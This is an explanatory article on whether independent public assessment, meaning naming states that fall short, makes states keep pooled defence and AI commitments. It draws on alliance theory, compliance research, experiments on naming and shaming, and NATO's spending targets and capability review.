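# Independent assessment of whether states keep shared defence and AI commitments

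## How a public assessment is supposed to make states keep their promises

Independent assessment is a way to hold states to agreements that no court or police force will enforce. A body outside the members' control checks whether each state has kept its promises, then publishes the names of those that have not. Governments have tried versions of this in defence, finance and aviation. It could also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have begun to make promises to one another about testing the most capable models and reporting compute, the computing power used to train and run them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new international bodies in the field and treats the enforcement of standards as one of seven basic models for such bodies.

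The agreements at issue are pooled agreements, in which each member contributes to a benefit that all members share, such as collective defence or safer AI. The assessor is the body that checks whether members keep their commitments, and a laggard is a member that it judges to be behind. Opinions differ on what a state loses by being labelled a laggard. A reputational sanction is a loss that a state suffers only because others think worse of it or trust it less, while a material sanction is a loss of money, market access, protection or membership. The central question about these schemes is whether reputational sanctions alone can make states keep their promises, and the answer depends partly on why states fall short.

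### Why members hold back

In 1964 Belgium spent 3.7 per cent of its national product on defence, while the United States spent 9 per cent, even though Belgium was much closer to the Soviet army. NATO meant to defend West Germany and France in any case, and defending Belgium as well added almost nothing to the cost. A Belgian minister who was asked for another division had good reason to hesitate, because Belgium would pay the full cost, most of the added safety would go to other countries, and NATO would protect Belgium either way.

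Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) developed a theory of this temptation in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They observed that NATO's members had systematically failed to supply the number of divisions they had themselves declared necessary. They explained the shortfall by treating deterrence as a public good, because members cannot easily exclude an ally that has not paid, and protecting one more country takes little or nothing away from the rest. Each ally therefore buys more defence only while the next unit is worth at least its price to that ally. The group would do best to keep buying while the next unit is worth at least its price to all of them combined. Suppose a new brigade costs 100 and each of three allies values it at 40. Together they value it at 120, so they ought to have it, but none of them will pay 100 for it alone.

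The burden also tends to fall on the largest member. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs, but Big Atlantis wants more defence. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they kept buying these amounts as allies, each would have the benefit of 14 units, and neither would think the last unit worth its price. Big Atlantis therefore cuts its purchases until the total is back to 10. That is still more than the 4 units Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. In practice the result is less extreme, because free protection saves the small ally money and it spends some of the saving on defence.

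The 1964 figures loosely fit the pattern. Across fourteen NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent of it on defence, a share second only to that of the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the theory of shared goods does not apply to forces that serve a purely national purpose. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993), a survey of the field, describes how later economists built this into the theory with the "joint product" model, in which the same spending yields both shared and private benefits.

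Olson and Zeckhauser also looked at contributions to the United Nations, where experts set each member a quota. Among 97 members, the larger economies came closer to paying their quotas in full. They found it striking that small states fell behind even though members in arrears risked losing prestige and membership rights. They concluded that moral suasion was "ineffective" because low contributions came from national interest, and they recommended changing the incentives. They cited NATO's fund for pipelines and depots as a model. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every addition, and the smaller economies tended to pay more in proportion to their income than the larger ones.

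Public assessment tries to attach a penalty to shirking, without changing what it costs states to contribute. It can therefore address free-riding only when a state enjoys the shared benefit while contributing less than it promised. Little Atlantis buys nothing, but it never promised to buy anything, so an assessor would have nothing to report.

### The work of an assessor

An assessment first has to establish what each state has promised. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist armed attack, a phrase that Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, cite as an example of remarkably general language in a durable treaty. Hardly any conduct would clearly breach it. A percentage of national income, such as NATO's later spending target, is easier to assess because it can be measured, though detailed rules also create loopholes.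 States write the promise themselves, because international law binds them only by consent. Independence at this stage means that the assessor sets the method of measurement before seeing any figures, and that a state cannot change the method after seeing its own result.

Next the assessor collects reports, but many states do not send them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption as required. An assessor needs the authority to set the form and deadline for reports, and to record which states have not sent them.

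The assessment then verifies each state's report by comparing it with evidence that the state does not control. Treaties differ greatly in how they do this. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, points out that the organisation behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out both routine and special inspections, but human rights committees work largely from what governments and campaigners send them. A state that checks itself conscientiously may still fail to convince others. When the Reagan administration tested parts for a space-based missile defence, a special unit in the Pentagon measured each test against detailed internal rules and found it compatible with the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Independence matters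 most at this step, so the assessed state must not be able to pick the inspectors, cut their budget or withhold the evidence.

The state can reply before the assessor reaches a conclusion. It may correct an error, argue that the rule means something else, or explain that it tried to comply but could not. Chayes and Chayes compare such pleas to defences in a trial, because if the other parties accept a plea, then strictly speaking no violation took place. Under a fair procedure, the state has a fixed number of weeks to reply and the assessor publishes the reply beside its own text, but the state cannot delay publication.

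The finding follows the reply and settles whether the state complied. It is then published. World trade law shows why it matters who can block a report at this stage. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute, including the loser, could veto the panel's report. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe how the World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so that a report now stands unless every member agrees to reject it.

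Last, the assessor passes its finding to whoever decides what to do about it. This is usually a different body, often a meeting of ministers, which does not share the assessor's independence. Ministers can read a damning report and do nothing. The trade system reduced this risk too, by making approval for retaliation automatic unless all members object or the offender withdraws the measure or provides compensation.

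In peer review, the other members replace the outside body, either doing the checking themselves or approving the report before it appears. This has advantages. Officials from another defence ministry know the subject, and a government may show an ally papers that it would refuse to a stranger. Fellow members are also harmed by a shortfall, which ought to make them strict. But the reviewing state will later be reviewed itself, and it may soon need the vote of the state that fell short on another matter. An assessor whose report needs the members' approval fails the test of independence, even if its staff are beyond reproach.

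### When exposure changes the outcome

A simple inequality shows what all this effort is meant to achieve. A state keeps its promise when

c < p(R + M)

Here c is what the state gains by breaching, p is the chance that the breach is found and made public, R is the resulting reputational loss, and M is any material sanction. An assessor mainly affects p. Suppose c is 10, M is 0, and an assessor raises p from 0.3 to 0.8.

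| Reputational loss (R) | Expected loss without the assessor (p = 0.3) | Expected loss with the assessor (p = 0.8) | Result when c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.5 | 12 | The state now complies |
| 8 | 2.4 | 6.4 | The state breaches either way |

In the second row, better inspection alone cannot make the state comply, because even if exposure were certain, the state would lose only 8, which is less than it gains by breaking its promise. A material sanction is also needed, and it must exceed 4.5 at p = 0.8 and 25 at p = 0.3. An assessor can therefore be worth having where reputation alone fails, because it makes a modest penalty sufficient. These thresholds assume that the penalty always follows a finding. If ministers impose it only half the time, it must be twice as large.

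The assessment must also be accurate, because a state that expects to be listed whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. The deterrent is the difference between the risk of being listed after a breach and the risk of being listed while complying. In the first row, if the assessor wrongly names one compliant state in ten, the extra penalty for breaching falls from 12 to 10.5, which is barely enough to deter a breach. If it wrongly names two in ten, the extra penalty falls to 9 and the state breaches. A right of reply can help correct such errors, so there is a practical argument for it as well as one based on fairness.

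### Is reputation a large enough penalty?

The inequality treats breach as a choice, but Chayes and Chayes think states seldom breach a treaty deliberately. In their view, it is more often because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or the required change takes years. Their best example is the Montreal Protocol, where an expert group found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Raising p or R against such a state would punish it without changing what it does. A useful assessor would find out what had gone wrong and send assistance.

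It is hard to say how widely this argument applies. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they offer a propensity to comply as a working assumption. It suits a poor country with a new environmental ministry better than a rich ally with a small army, which is presumably able to buy more equipment. They also discuss at least one breach that was widely regarded as deliberate. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the anti-ballistic missile treaty allowed such radars only on the periphery of the country. The United States complained for years, never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and eventually got an admission and a promise to remove the installation. Washington had also tied the matter to progress on future arms agreements, which Moscow presumably wanted, so patient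 argument may not explain the outcome by itself.

Downs and colleagues agree that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this tells us little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a better-funded district, counts the wrong notes, and finds no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom sign ones they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway.

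Deeper promises need heavier penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the worked model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even if punishment lasts for ever, no cut larger than 37.19 per cent will hold. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the direction matters for assessment. As a promise deepens, c rises, and a reputational loss that was more than enough for the old promise may not be enough for the new one.

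Their historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great navies between the world wars, was ambitious, and the parties broke it repeatedly. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated more systematically. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Both p and M were therefore low, so the case cannot show which mattered more. The arms treaties of the late Cold War count against their thesis, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and might have disarmed regardless. That is plausible, but a reply of this kind could explain away almost any awkward case.

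Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, gives reputation much more weight in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and finds three reasons for them to comply anyway, which Thompson summarises as the fear that others will stop cooperating in response, the fear of punishment, and the need to look trustworthy to future partners. Guzman thinks the third is especially useful in pooled agreements. Retaliating in kind works badly there, since a country that pollutes more to punish a polluter harms everyone. Many states can lower their opinion of the polluter at the same time without giving anything up.

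Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, disputes that concern for reputation will make states keep a pooled agreement. A bad reputation hurts a state because others exclude it from later deals, but excluding it from a pooled agreement also deprives the other members of its contribution. Members of a climate treaty are unlikely to bar a country that missed its target from the next treaty, because they need its participation, and they may well offer it easier terms. Olson and Zeckhauser had made much the same point about alliances, where the threat to expel an ally is hard to believe because every member loses if the enemy then takes over that country. The objection seems right for members the others cannot do without, but it has less force where a benefit can be withheld from one state without reducing it for the rest.

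Brewster's other objection is that the state's reputation suffers when a promise is broken, but the decision to break it belongs to a government that may be gone in two years. Foreign observers know this, and may forgive a country once its voters have changed the government. She adds that Guzman offers no way to measure reputational loss, so his theory can explain any act of compliance after the fact. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss with experiments and treaty statistics.

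In 2002, George Downs, who co-wrote the orchestra story, and Michael Jones raised a further difficulty. They argued that a state has several reputations, so a breach in one field may reveal little about its conduct in another. Guzman's answer is that the damage does spread, but weakens as the fields become less related. Brewster thinks it may not spread at all. A country that elects a Green government, for example, might become a more reliable partner on the environment and a less reliable one on trade. Whether an assessor works can depend on who is right. If 7 of a state's loss of 15 comes from suspicion in other fields, and that suspicion never arises, the loss falls to 8 and the state moves from the first row of the table to the second.

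Some breaches may harm a state more than this suggests. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that a state that breaks a security commitment signals a threatening lack of restraint, which harms it separately from any trouble it has in finding treaty partners. This probably applies to hiding a large AI training run from partners, which might frighten them a good deal, but not to buying too few tanks.

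In a 2005 article on why governments comply, Dai shifted the argument to domestic politics. On this account, a government answers to domestic groups, some of which benefit from compliance while others lose from it. Each group's influence depends on its votes and on how well it can tell what the government is doing. Even a weak international body can therefore matter, because its reports inform people who have influence over the government. This partly answers Brewster's worry about short-lived governments, since they care most about the next election. It also means that R can be small, or even negative. A government whose voters prefer spending on hospitals to spending on brigades may lose no support at home when an assessor reports that it is lagging behind.

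## Experiments and statistics on whether naming states changes their conduct

Researchers can best isolate the effect of public criticism in an experiment, because they decide who is criticised. But the subjects are students or voters rather than governments. The effect is harder to isolate in studies of real governments, because critics choose their targets and usually choose badly behaved ones.

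### Promises and payments in a laboratory game

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own target, and experts and other members then review its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a small version of this process at the University of Magdeburg. They put 195 students into 39 groups of five and gave each student 20 poker chips, 5 worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Each chip paid into the common pot earned every player in the group €0.05. If a group paid in 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points, to zero at 100 chips.

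These payoffs reproduce the temptation to free-ride. Above the threshold, each €1 chip a player contributes returns only €0.45 to that player (€0.05 directly and €0.40 through reduced risk), but €2.25 to the group as a whole. Counting a €19 fund that players could not spend on chips, each would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

Each group chose a target for its total, each member pledged an amount, and the members then paid in over two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Ten groups played only this game. In the other groups, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, and everyone saw each player's average grade. Some of these groups did the grading after the pledges, others between the two rounds of payment, and the rest at the end.

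Grading clearly raised what the players said they would do. They proposed an average target of 79 chips without grading, and about 13 more when grading came after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose too, because players pledged more when their group had a higher target.

The effect on actual payments was much weaker. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds made no statistically significant difference. Groups that graded at the end paid in 19 per cent more than groups without grading, but P was 0.112, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine even if grading had no effect. If the effect is real, it matters, because the average risk of the €20 loss was 62 per cent in these groups and 84 per cent in the groups without grading. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

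Free riders were much of the reason some groups contributed little. Groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had on average 1.66 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the most successful groups. Other players saw these small contributions and cut their own in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that relying on review alone to change free riders' behaviour would be imprudent.

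However, the players in every version could see exactly what each of the others had paid, so the grades added disapproval but no information. In the compliance inequality, p was already 1 without a review. The game therefore did not test an assessor's main contribution, which is to discover shortfalls. The players also had little reputation to lose, because they were anonymous and had no later deals from which the others could exclude them.

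### Foreign criticism and domestic approval

If Dai is right that governments comply mainly to satisfy groups at home, criticism from abroad should matter most when it changes what voters think. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether it does with four survey experiments in the United States. In the first, 2,884 adults read about a future in which their country had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers randomly varied what the government then did and whether "many countries" said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

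| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that delivered a fifth of what it had promised got most of the credit, and keeping the whole promise would have raised its approval by only 9 more points. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gain from full compliance rose to about 30 points. Criticism barely changed approval of a government that had done nothing, probably because so few people approved of it already. Public assessment may therefore have most effect on a state that has kept part of its promise and presents that as enough.

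Governments can also respond to criticism. In two follow-up experiments, with 1,160 and 1,214 participants, the government either apologised and promised to do more, or told other countries that they had no right to meddle. For the government that had cut emissions by 5 per cent, the apology reduced the loss of approval from 22 points to 8. Defiance reduced it only to 16, and it backfired among Democrats. An apology is easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz leave open how long voters would keep accepting apologies. A yearly assessment would make the apology harder to repeat, since each new report could compare the promise in the last one with what the government had done since.

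These figures may overstate the effect of real criticism, because every participant in the critical versions read about it, while many voters would never hear of it. They may also understate what an assessor could do, because participants in all versions knew what the government had promised and delivered, whereas real voters might first learn this from the assessor. The experiment measured only approval of a hypothetical climate policy in one country, and a government that lost 22 points on that question might still win the next election because of other issues, such as taxes.

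### Why the states on the list look worse

Evidence on what governments do comes mostly from comparing states that critics have named with states they have not. These comparisons suffer from selection bias because the named states were usually behaving badly already, so the two groups would have differed even without criticism. Suppose a researcher scores abuses from 0 to 10, an assessor names the states that score 8 but not those that score 3, and naming lowers a state's score by 1. A year later the named states score 7 and the others still score 3, so a simple comparison makes naming look harmful even though it reduced abuses.

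Following the same states over time does not fully solve the problem, and can reverse the error. If the assessor names states after an unusually bad year, many of them would have improved anyway, but the criticism will seem to have helped. Critics may also notice that a government is preparing a crackdown and speak up just before it begins, so that the criticism seems to have caused the violence. Researchers can adjust for income or past repression, but they cannot observe what a government was privately planning.

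This problem affects a well-known study by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, *Sticks and Stones* (2008). It examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments often reduced some abuses after public criticism while continuing or even increasing others. Schmidt's *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (2025) notes that Hafner-Burton expected criticism to improve elections and political participation even where it worsened other human rights practices. One explanation is that a government can change an electoral law more easily than it can change how its police treat prisoners. Another is that a ruler who gives in to pressure over one abuse may turn to a different one, for example by allowing a contested election but having opponents beaten in order to win it. Both explanations are plausible, but it is hard to tell from such data whether the criticism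 caused the later abuses or only came before them.

Schmidt used the Universal Periodic Review, in which every member of the United Nations (UN) answers questions from other members about its human rights record, to avoid selection bias. In September 2007 the UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order of the reviews, so the states under review in a given year should resemble the rest. The largest exception to the lottery was a group of 56 states whose review year depended on when their term on the Council ended.

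Schmidt used records for all UN members from 2008 to 2020 and found that governments changed some policies in the year of their review. The chance that a state would grant an amnesty to political opponents rose from 2.43 to 4.44 per cent, and the chance that it would begin prosecuting its own officials for abuses rose from 13.5 to 18.2 per cent. Truth commissions, which investigate past abuses, became rarer, with 28 created in years without a review and only one in a review year. Torture, political killings and overall respect for human rights did not change.

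Schmidt thinks that governments under review do things that look good and avoid things that might expose more wrongdoing. A government can release prisoners at short notice, but a truth commission may turn up evidence for the next review. This is a concern for anyone designing an assessment, because a state that expects scrutiny has a reason to destroy or withhold the evidence the assessor needs. However, the result for truth commissions rests on few cases, and the results for both truth commissions and prosecutions are less certain when the analysis treats the dates of the 56 Council members as fixed. Because every state is reviewed, the lottery also cannot show how governments would behave without reviews.

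In January 2013, Israel became the first state to stay away from its review. It took part that October after months of pressure, and its delegation then announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. But Israel had already agreed to the releases as a confidence-building measure with the Palestinians, so the review may have affected only their timing.

### Changing the law and changing the workplace

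The International Labour Organization (ILO) has little power to punish its members and relies heavily on reports. A committee of 20 legal experts sends governments questionnaires about the labour conventions they have ratified, and publishes the names of those that fall short or do not reply. Faradj Koliev, Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg studied the effects in *Reporting Matters* (2020), a chapter in a volume edited by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons. They found that ILO reports led to lasting improvements in labour rights, especially where violations were severe. Some of the improvement came quickly, and more followed when reporting continued for several years. The effect was stronger in democracies and in states with the resources to fix the problems, which fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that some states fail to comply because they lack the means.

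Their analysis does not separate better laws from better treatment of workers. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) separates the two for 177 states between 1985 and 2012, and compares the expert committee with another ILO committee that hears complaints from unions, employers and campaign groups. The experts' reports led to better laws but no measurable change in how workers were treated, while reports on complaints improved both.

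Ma attributes the difference to the evidence. The experts work mainly from what governments tell them, so they can check the text of a statute but seldom see what happens in a factory. A union can describe arrests and dismissals that no government would volunteer. This supports the case for verification, but the measure of labour rights is not fully independent of the reports under study, because it draws on publications by the ILO as well as the US State Department and an international trade union confederation. If the ILO stopped criticising a country, the country's score could improve even if its workplaces stayed the same. There is also selection bias, because unions choose when to complain and cannot easily do so where the government has suppressed them.

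### Criticism from friends

The source of a criticism may matter as much as its content. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) examines 41,066 recommendations that states made to one another in the Universal Periodic Review, where the state under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. States accepted 96 per cent of those that offered praise or asked for very little, 84 per cent of general requests, and 56 per cent of demands for a specific change in conduct.

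Terman and Voeten measured how close each pair of states was by their UN votes, military alliances, arms sales and aid. States criticised their partners more gently, but a state was more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than one of similar content and severity from a state with weaker ties. A partner's criticism is harder to dismiss as propaganda than an enemy's, because the partner risks something by speaking.

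States do not carry out every recommendation they accept. Terman and Voeten cite a count by UPR Info, an organisation that follows the reviews. UPR Info found that after two and a half years, states had at least partly implemented 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of the others. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of acceptance, since governments find it easy to accept what they already plan to do.

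These results complicate the case against peer review because fellow members, though lenient reviewers, may have influence that an outside body lacks. In a later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that adversaries are quick to condemn abuses and often provoke the opposite of what they demand. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the argument, *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

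In the last of Tingley and Tomz's experiments, with 2,878 participants, foreign criticism lowered American voters' approval of the 5 per cent cut by 13 to 19 points, with no clear difference between criticism from allies and from other countries. The results on human rights may differ because the subject is different, or because voters react differently from foreign ministries. A ministry has to consider what an ally might stop supplying. If it listens to allies for that reason, some of what appears to be concern for reputation is fear of material sanctions.

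The United States can withdraw trade benefits from countries that mistreat workers. *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025), a statistical study of such cases, found that political closeness to the United States, measured by similar votes at the UN, predicted improvement better than dependence on the benefits did, even though the most dependent countries had the most to lose. It concludes that enforcement works more through reputation and strategic calculation than through outright coercion. But a trade penalty was possible in every case, so the study cannot show that reputation would have been enough without it.

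Governments also disagree about whether to add such penalties. Dannenberg and other researchers later studied trade measures as a way to close the enforcement gap that naming and shaming leaves in the Paris Agreement. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to regard trade measures as legitimate and useful, while other countries saw them as a greater risk to cooperation.

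### Doing Business and pressure on the assessor

Few assessments have influenced legislation as much as *Doing Business*, the World Bank's yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Ma cites research by Rush Doshi, Kelley and Simmons as evidence that the ranking led governments to reform their policies and institutions. The index carried no penalty of its own, but a low ranking might put off investors, so its influence does not prove that embarrassment alone was enough to change policy.

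Kelley and Simmons have a general explanation for the power of rankings, which Schmidt applies to the human rights reviews. Their explanation is that regular, public ratings make it easy to compare a country with its neighbours and with its own past. The ratings can then embarrass officials in front of their peers, prompt groups and governments abroad to apply pressure, or lead people at home to demand reform. According to Terman and Voeten, Kelley and Simmons also argue, in work on human trafficking, that ratings have influence when their creator has status and credibility.

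Governments may respond by improving whatever the ranking measures and neglecting the rest. Schmidt cites a study of the Millennium Development Goals, a set of UN targets that included primary school enrolment but not secondary enrolment. According to the study, unaccountable governments moved resources from secondary to primary enrolment.

It can also be easier for a state to get its ranking changed than to reform. The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in 2021 after irregularities in the data came to light. Investigators hired by the Bank reported that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition, moving it from 85th place to 78th. Chinese officials had complained about their position, and the Bank wanted China's support for an increase in its capital. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings.

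The World Bank belongs to the governments that *Doing Business* ranked, and it depends on them for money. According to the investigators, managers who wanted China's support had reason enough to please it, so China did not need to choose the staff or block the report. The ranking's success increased the pressure on the Bank, because governments had reason to lobby over the list only if investors and voters took notice of it.

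## NATO's defence spending targets

NATO has tried using public assessment to address the problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described. In 2006 its defence ministers agreed that each member should spend 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) on defence. Heads of government adopted the figure at a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. NATO publishes a yearly table of each member's spending, so anyone can see which members miss the target.

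The pledge was loosely worded at first. *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing* (Becker, 2017) quotes the wording, under which allies would "aim to move towards" 2 per cent "within a decade", so an ally that spent 1.4 per cent in 2024 could still say it had aimed for the target. The allies also undertook to spend a fifth of their defence budgets on major equipment, and in 2017 they agreed to write national plans for meeting the pledge. They did not commit to spending at least 2 per cent every year until the Vilnius summit in 2023.

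At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO allies agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related areas by 2035. *Defence investment and NATO's 5% commitment* (NATO, 2026) divides the figure into two parts. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, which covers the armed forces and the capabilities NATO asks of each ally. Up to 1.5 per cent can go on related spending, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the arms industry. Each ally must submit an annual plan with a "credible, incremental path" to the 3.5 per cent, and in 2029 the allies will review the "trajectory and balance" of spending. They also agreed to take account of the strategic environment and new military requirements, so they could use the review to change the target instead of judging each ally's progress.

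### The published spending table

Governments report their figures to NATO, which applies a common definition of defence spending. The definition includes pensions for retired soldiers and research that never leads to a weapon, but excludes civil defence. Spending on police and coast guards counts only in proportion to the members who have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. NATO converts the totals to dollars at International Monetary Fund exchange rates and publishes them first as estimates, then as revised figures.

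Later revisions can change whether an ally is judged to have met the target. In March 2026 the secretary general's annual report stated that every ally with armed forces had met the 2 per cent guideline in 2025, although a footnote identified all the figures for that year as estimates. Ten allies had filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW. By July NATO had data on actual spending, which showed that three of those ten had spent less than 2 per cent. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an overview from an Estonian think tank, gives the revised figures as 1.86 per cent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania. The three governments may have meant to spend the money and failed, which happens easily when equipment arrives late. But Albania fell short by about a quarter of the target, which seems a lot for late deliveries to explain.

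The three allies did not stop NATO from publishing the revised figures, so in this case at least, the assessed states could not block the report. The evidence is weaker because the figures come from the governments under assessment, and NATO describes a common definition of defence spending but no inspection of their accounts. The secretary general, Mark Rutte, also has to hold the alliance together while his organisation reports on its members. Topky.sk's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* (2026) reported that when he named the three in June 2026, he added that their combined shortfall of $800 million was marginal beside total spending of $571 billion.

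NATO's budget is also vulnerable, because its members pay for it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said the same month that American payments towards NATO's running costs, about $790 million in 2026, would depend on whether other allies met their spending targets, according to CNA's *Hegseth tells NATO US will review force presence in Europe*. He aimed the threat at low spenders, but carrying it out would cut the income of the organisation that measures their spending.

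### Money and military strength

Two former NATO officials, Williams and Lunn (2024), object in *NATO's revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments* that the table measures the wrong thing. They write that the 2 per cent figure rested on "no practical calculation" and had nothing to do with capability, apart from an early claim that no country could sustain an adequate defence on less. It was meant to stop budgets from falling. A share of GDP measures only how much an ally spends, whether the money goes on pensions or air defences. The share can also rise because the economy shrinks. If a country spends 2 on defence from an economy of 100, and the economy shrinks to 95, its share rises to 2.1 per cent even though its spending hasn't changed.

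Defenders of the target reply that higher spending goes with greater military strength. An article in War on the Rocks found that defence spending as a share of GDP predicts a country's stock of ships, aircraft, heavy land weapons and missiles very well. The mix of spending has also improved. Allies put an average of 13 per cent of their defence budgets into equipment in 2014 and nearly 32 per cent in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60 per cent to 35 per cent, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). So the target seems a fair guide to whether the alliance is getting stronger. It is a worse guide to which of two allies contributes more. Greece is one of the few members that spend above 3.5 per cent, but it has long built its forces with Turkey, another member, in mind. As with Portugal in 1964, much of the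 benefit of its spending is national.

Douglas Lute, the US ambassador to NATO in 2014, recalls in FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024) that the allies' Wales pledge that year included measures of output as well as the 2 per cent spending target, but that the output measures got less public attention. NATO assesses what its members can do with their money in a separate process, which Lapsley and Vandier (2025) describe in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* as "little known outside defense ministries".

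### The confidential capability review

The NATO Defence Planning Process runs in four-year cycles, which NATO (2025) describes in *NATO Defence Planning Process*. The allies first agree how many operations they want to be able to carry out at once, and of what size. NATO's two strategic military commands work out the forces needed and, with NATO's civilian staff, divide them among the allies based on what is fair and reasonable for each. Defence ministers then adopt the resulting packages, called capability targets. In June 2025 they agreed targets that called for a fivefold increase in air and missile defence across the alliance and thousands more tanks and armoured vehicles.

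NATO checks progress twice in each cycle. Each ally fills in a survey about its forces, plans and budget. NATO's civilian staff then write a detailed analysis of that ally, and the military commands add a statement on how its plans affect NATO's ability to carry out its missions. The other allies examine the analysis and a shorter overview in committee. The approved overviews go into a capability report. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, must agree the report before defence ministers endorse it.

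NATO normally needs every ally's agreement, which would let an ally veto criticism of itself. In committee, the allies instead use a rule called "consensus minus one", under which that ally's objection does not count if all the others agree. The same rule applies when they set an ally's targets. It is stricter than the earlier world trade rule on blocking reports but weaker than the present one, because an ally can still block criticism by persuading another ally to object as well.

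Like the spending table, the review is weakened by its reliance on data from the allies. The commands' statement adds a professional judgement that the assessed government does not write, but the commands also helped to set the standard and have reason to set it high. Williams and Lunn recall that NATO's military deliberately asked for too much during the Cold War and that the allies never provided enough. When every ally falls short, a shortfall does little to identify which ones are shirking. Williams and Lunn still think the yearly pressure on governments gradually raised the forces available to NATO, but only at a pace that those governments found comfortable. This is the recollection of insiders rather than a measurement, but it fits Terman and Voeten's finding that states listen to their partners.

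The public sees very little of the review because allies generally choose not to release measures of what their forces can do. NATO therefore publishes the cruder of its two measures, spending, and keeps the better one, capability, mostly private. Allies have a good reason for this secrecy, since a list of missing air defences would be useful to Russia. But voters cannot punish a government for a shortfall they never hear about, so the pressure has to come from other ministries.

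### The record since 2014

Few allies met the 2 per cent target during the first eight years, but nearly all met it soon afterwards. The counts for 2014 and 2022 and the first estimate for 2025 come from CSIS, and the revised 2025 figure and the 2026 figure come from ICDS. The counts exclude Iceland, which has no armed forces.

| Year | Allies at 2 per cent or more |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 |
| 2022 | 7 of 29 |
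| 2025, first estimate | 31 of 31 |
| 2025, revised | 28 of 31 |
| 2026, estimate | 30 of 31 |

Slovenia is the exception in 2026, at 1.61 per cent. Its new government also plans to exceed 2 per cent, according to a note to NATO's table reported in iDNES.cz's *Česko letos splní dvouprocentní cíl výdajů na obranu, ukazují odhady NATO* (2026). The 2026 estimates warrant the same caution as the first estimates for 2025.

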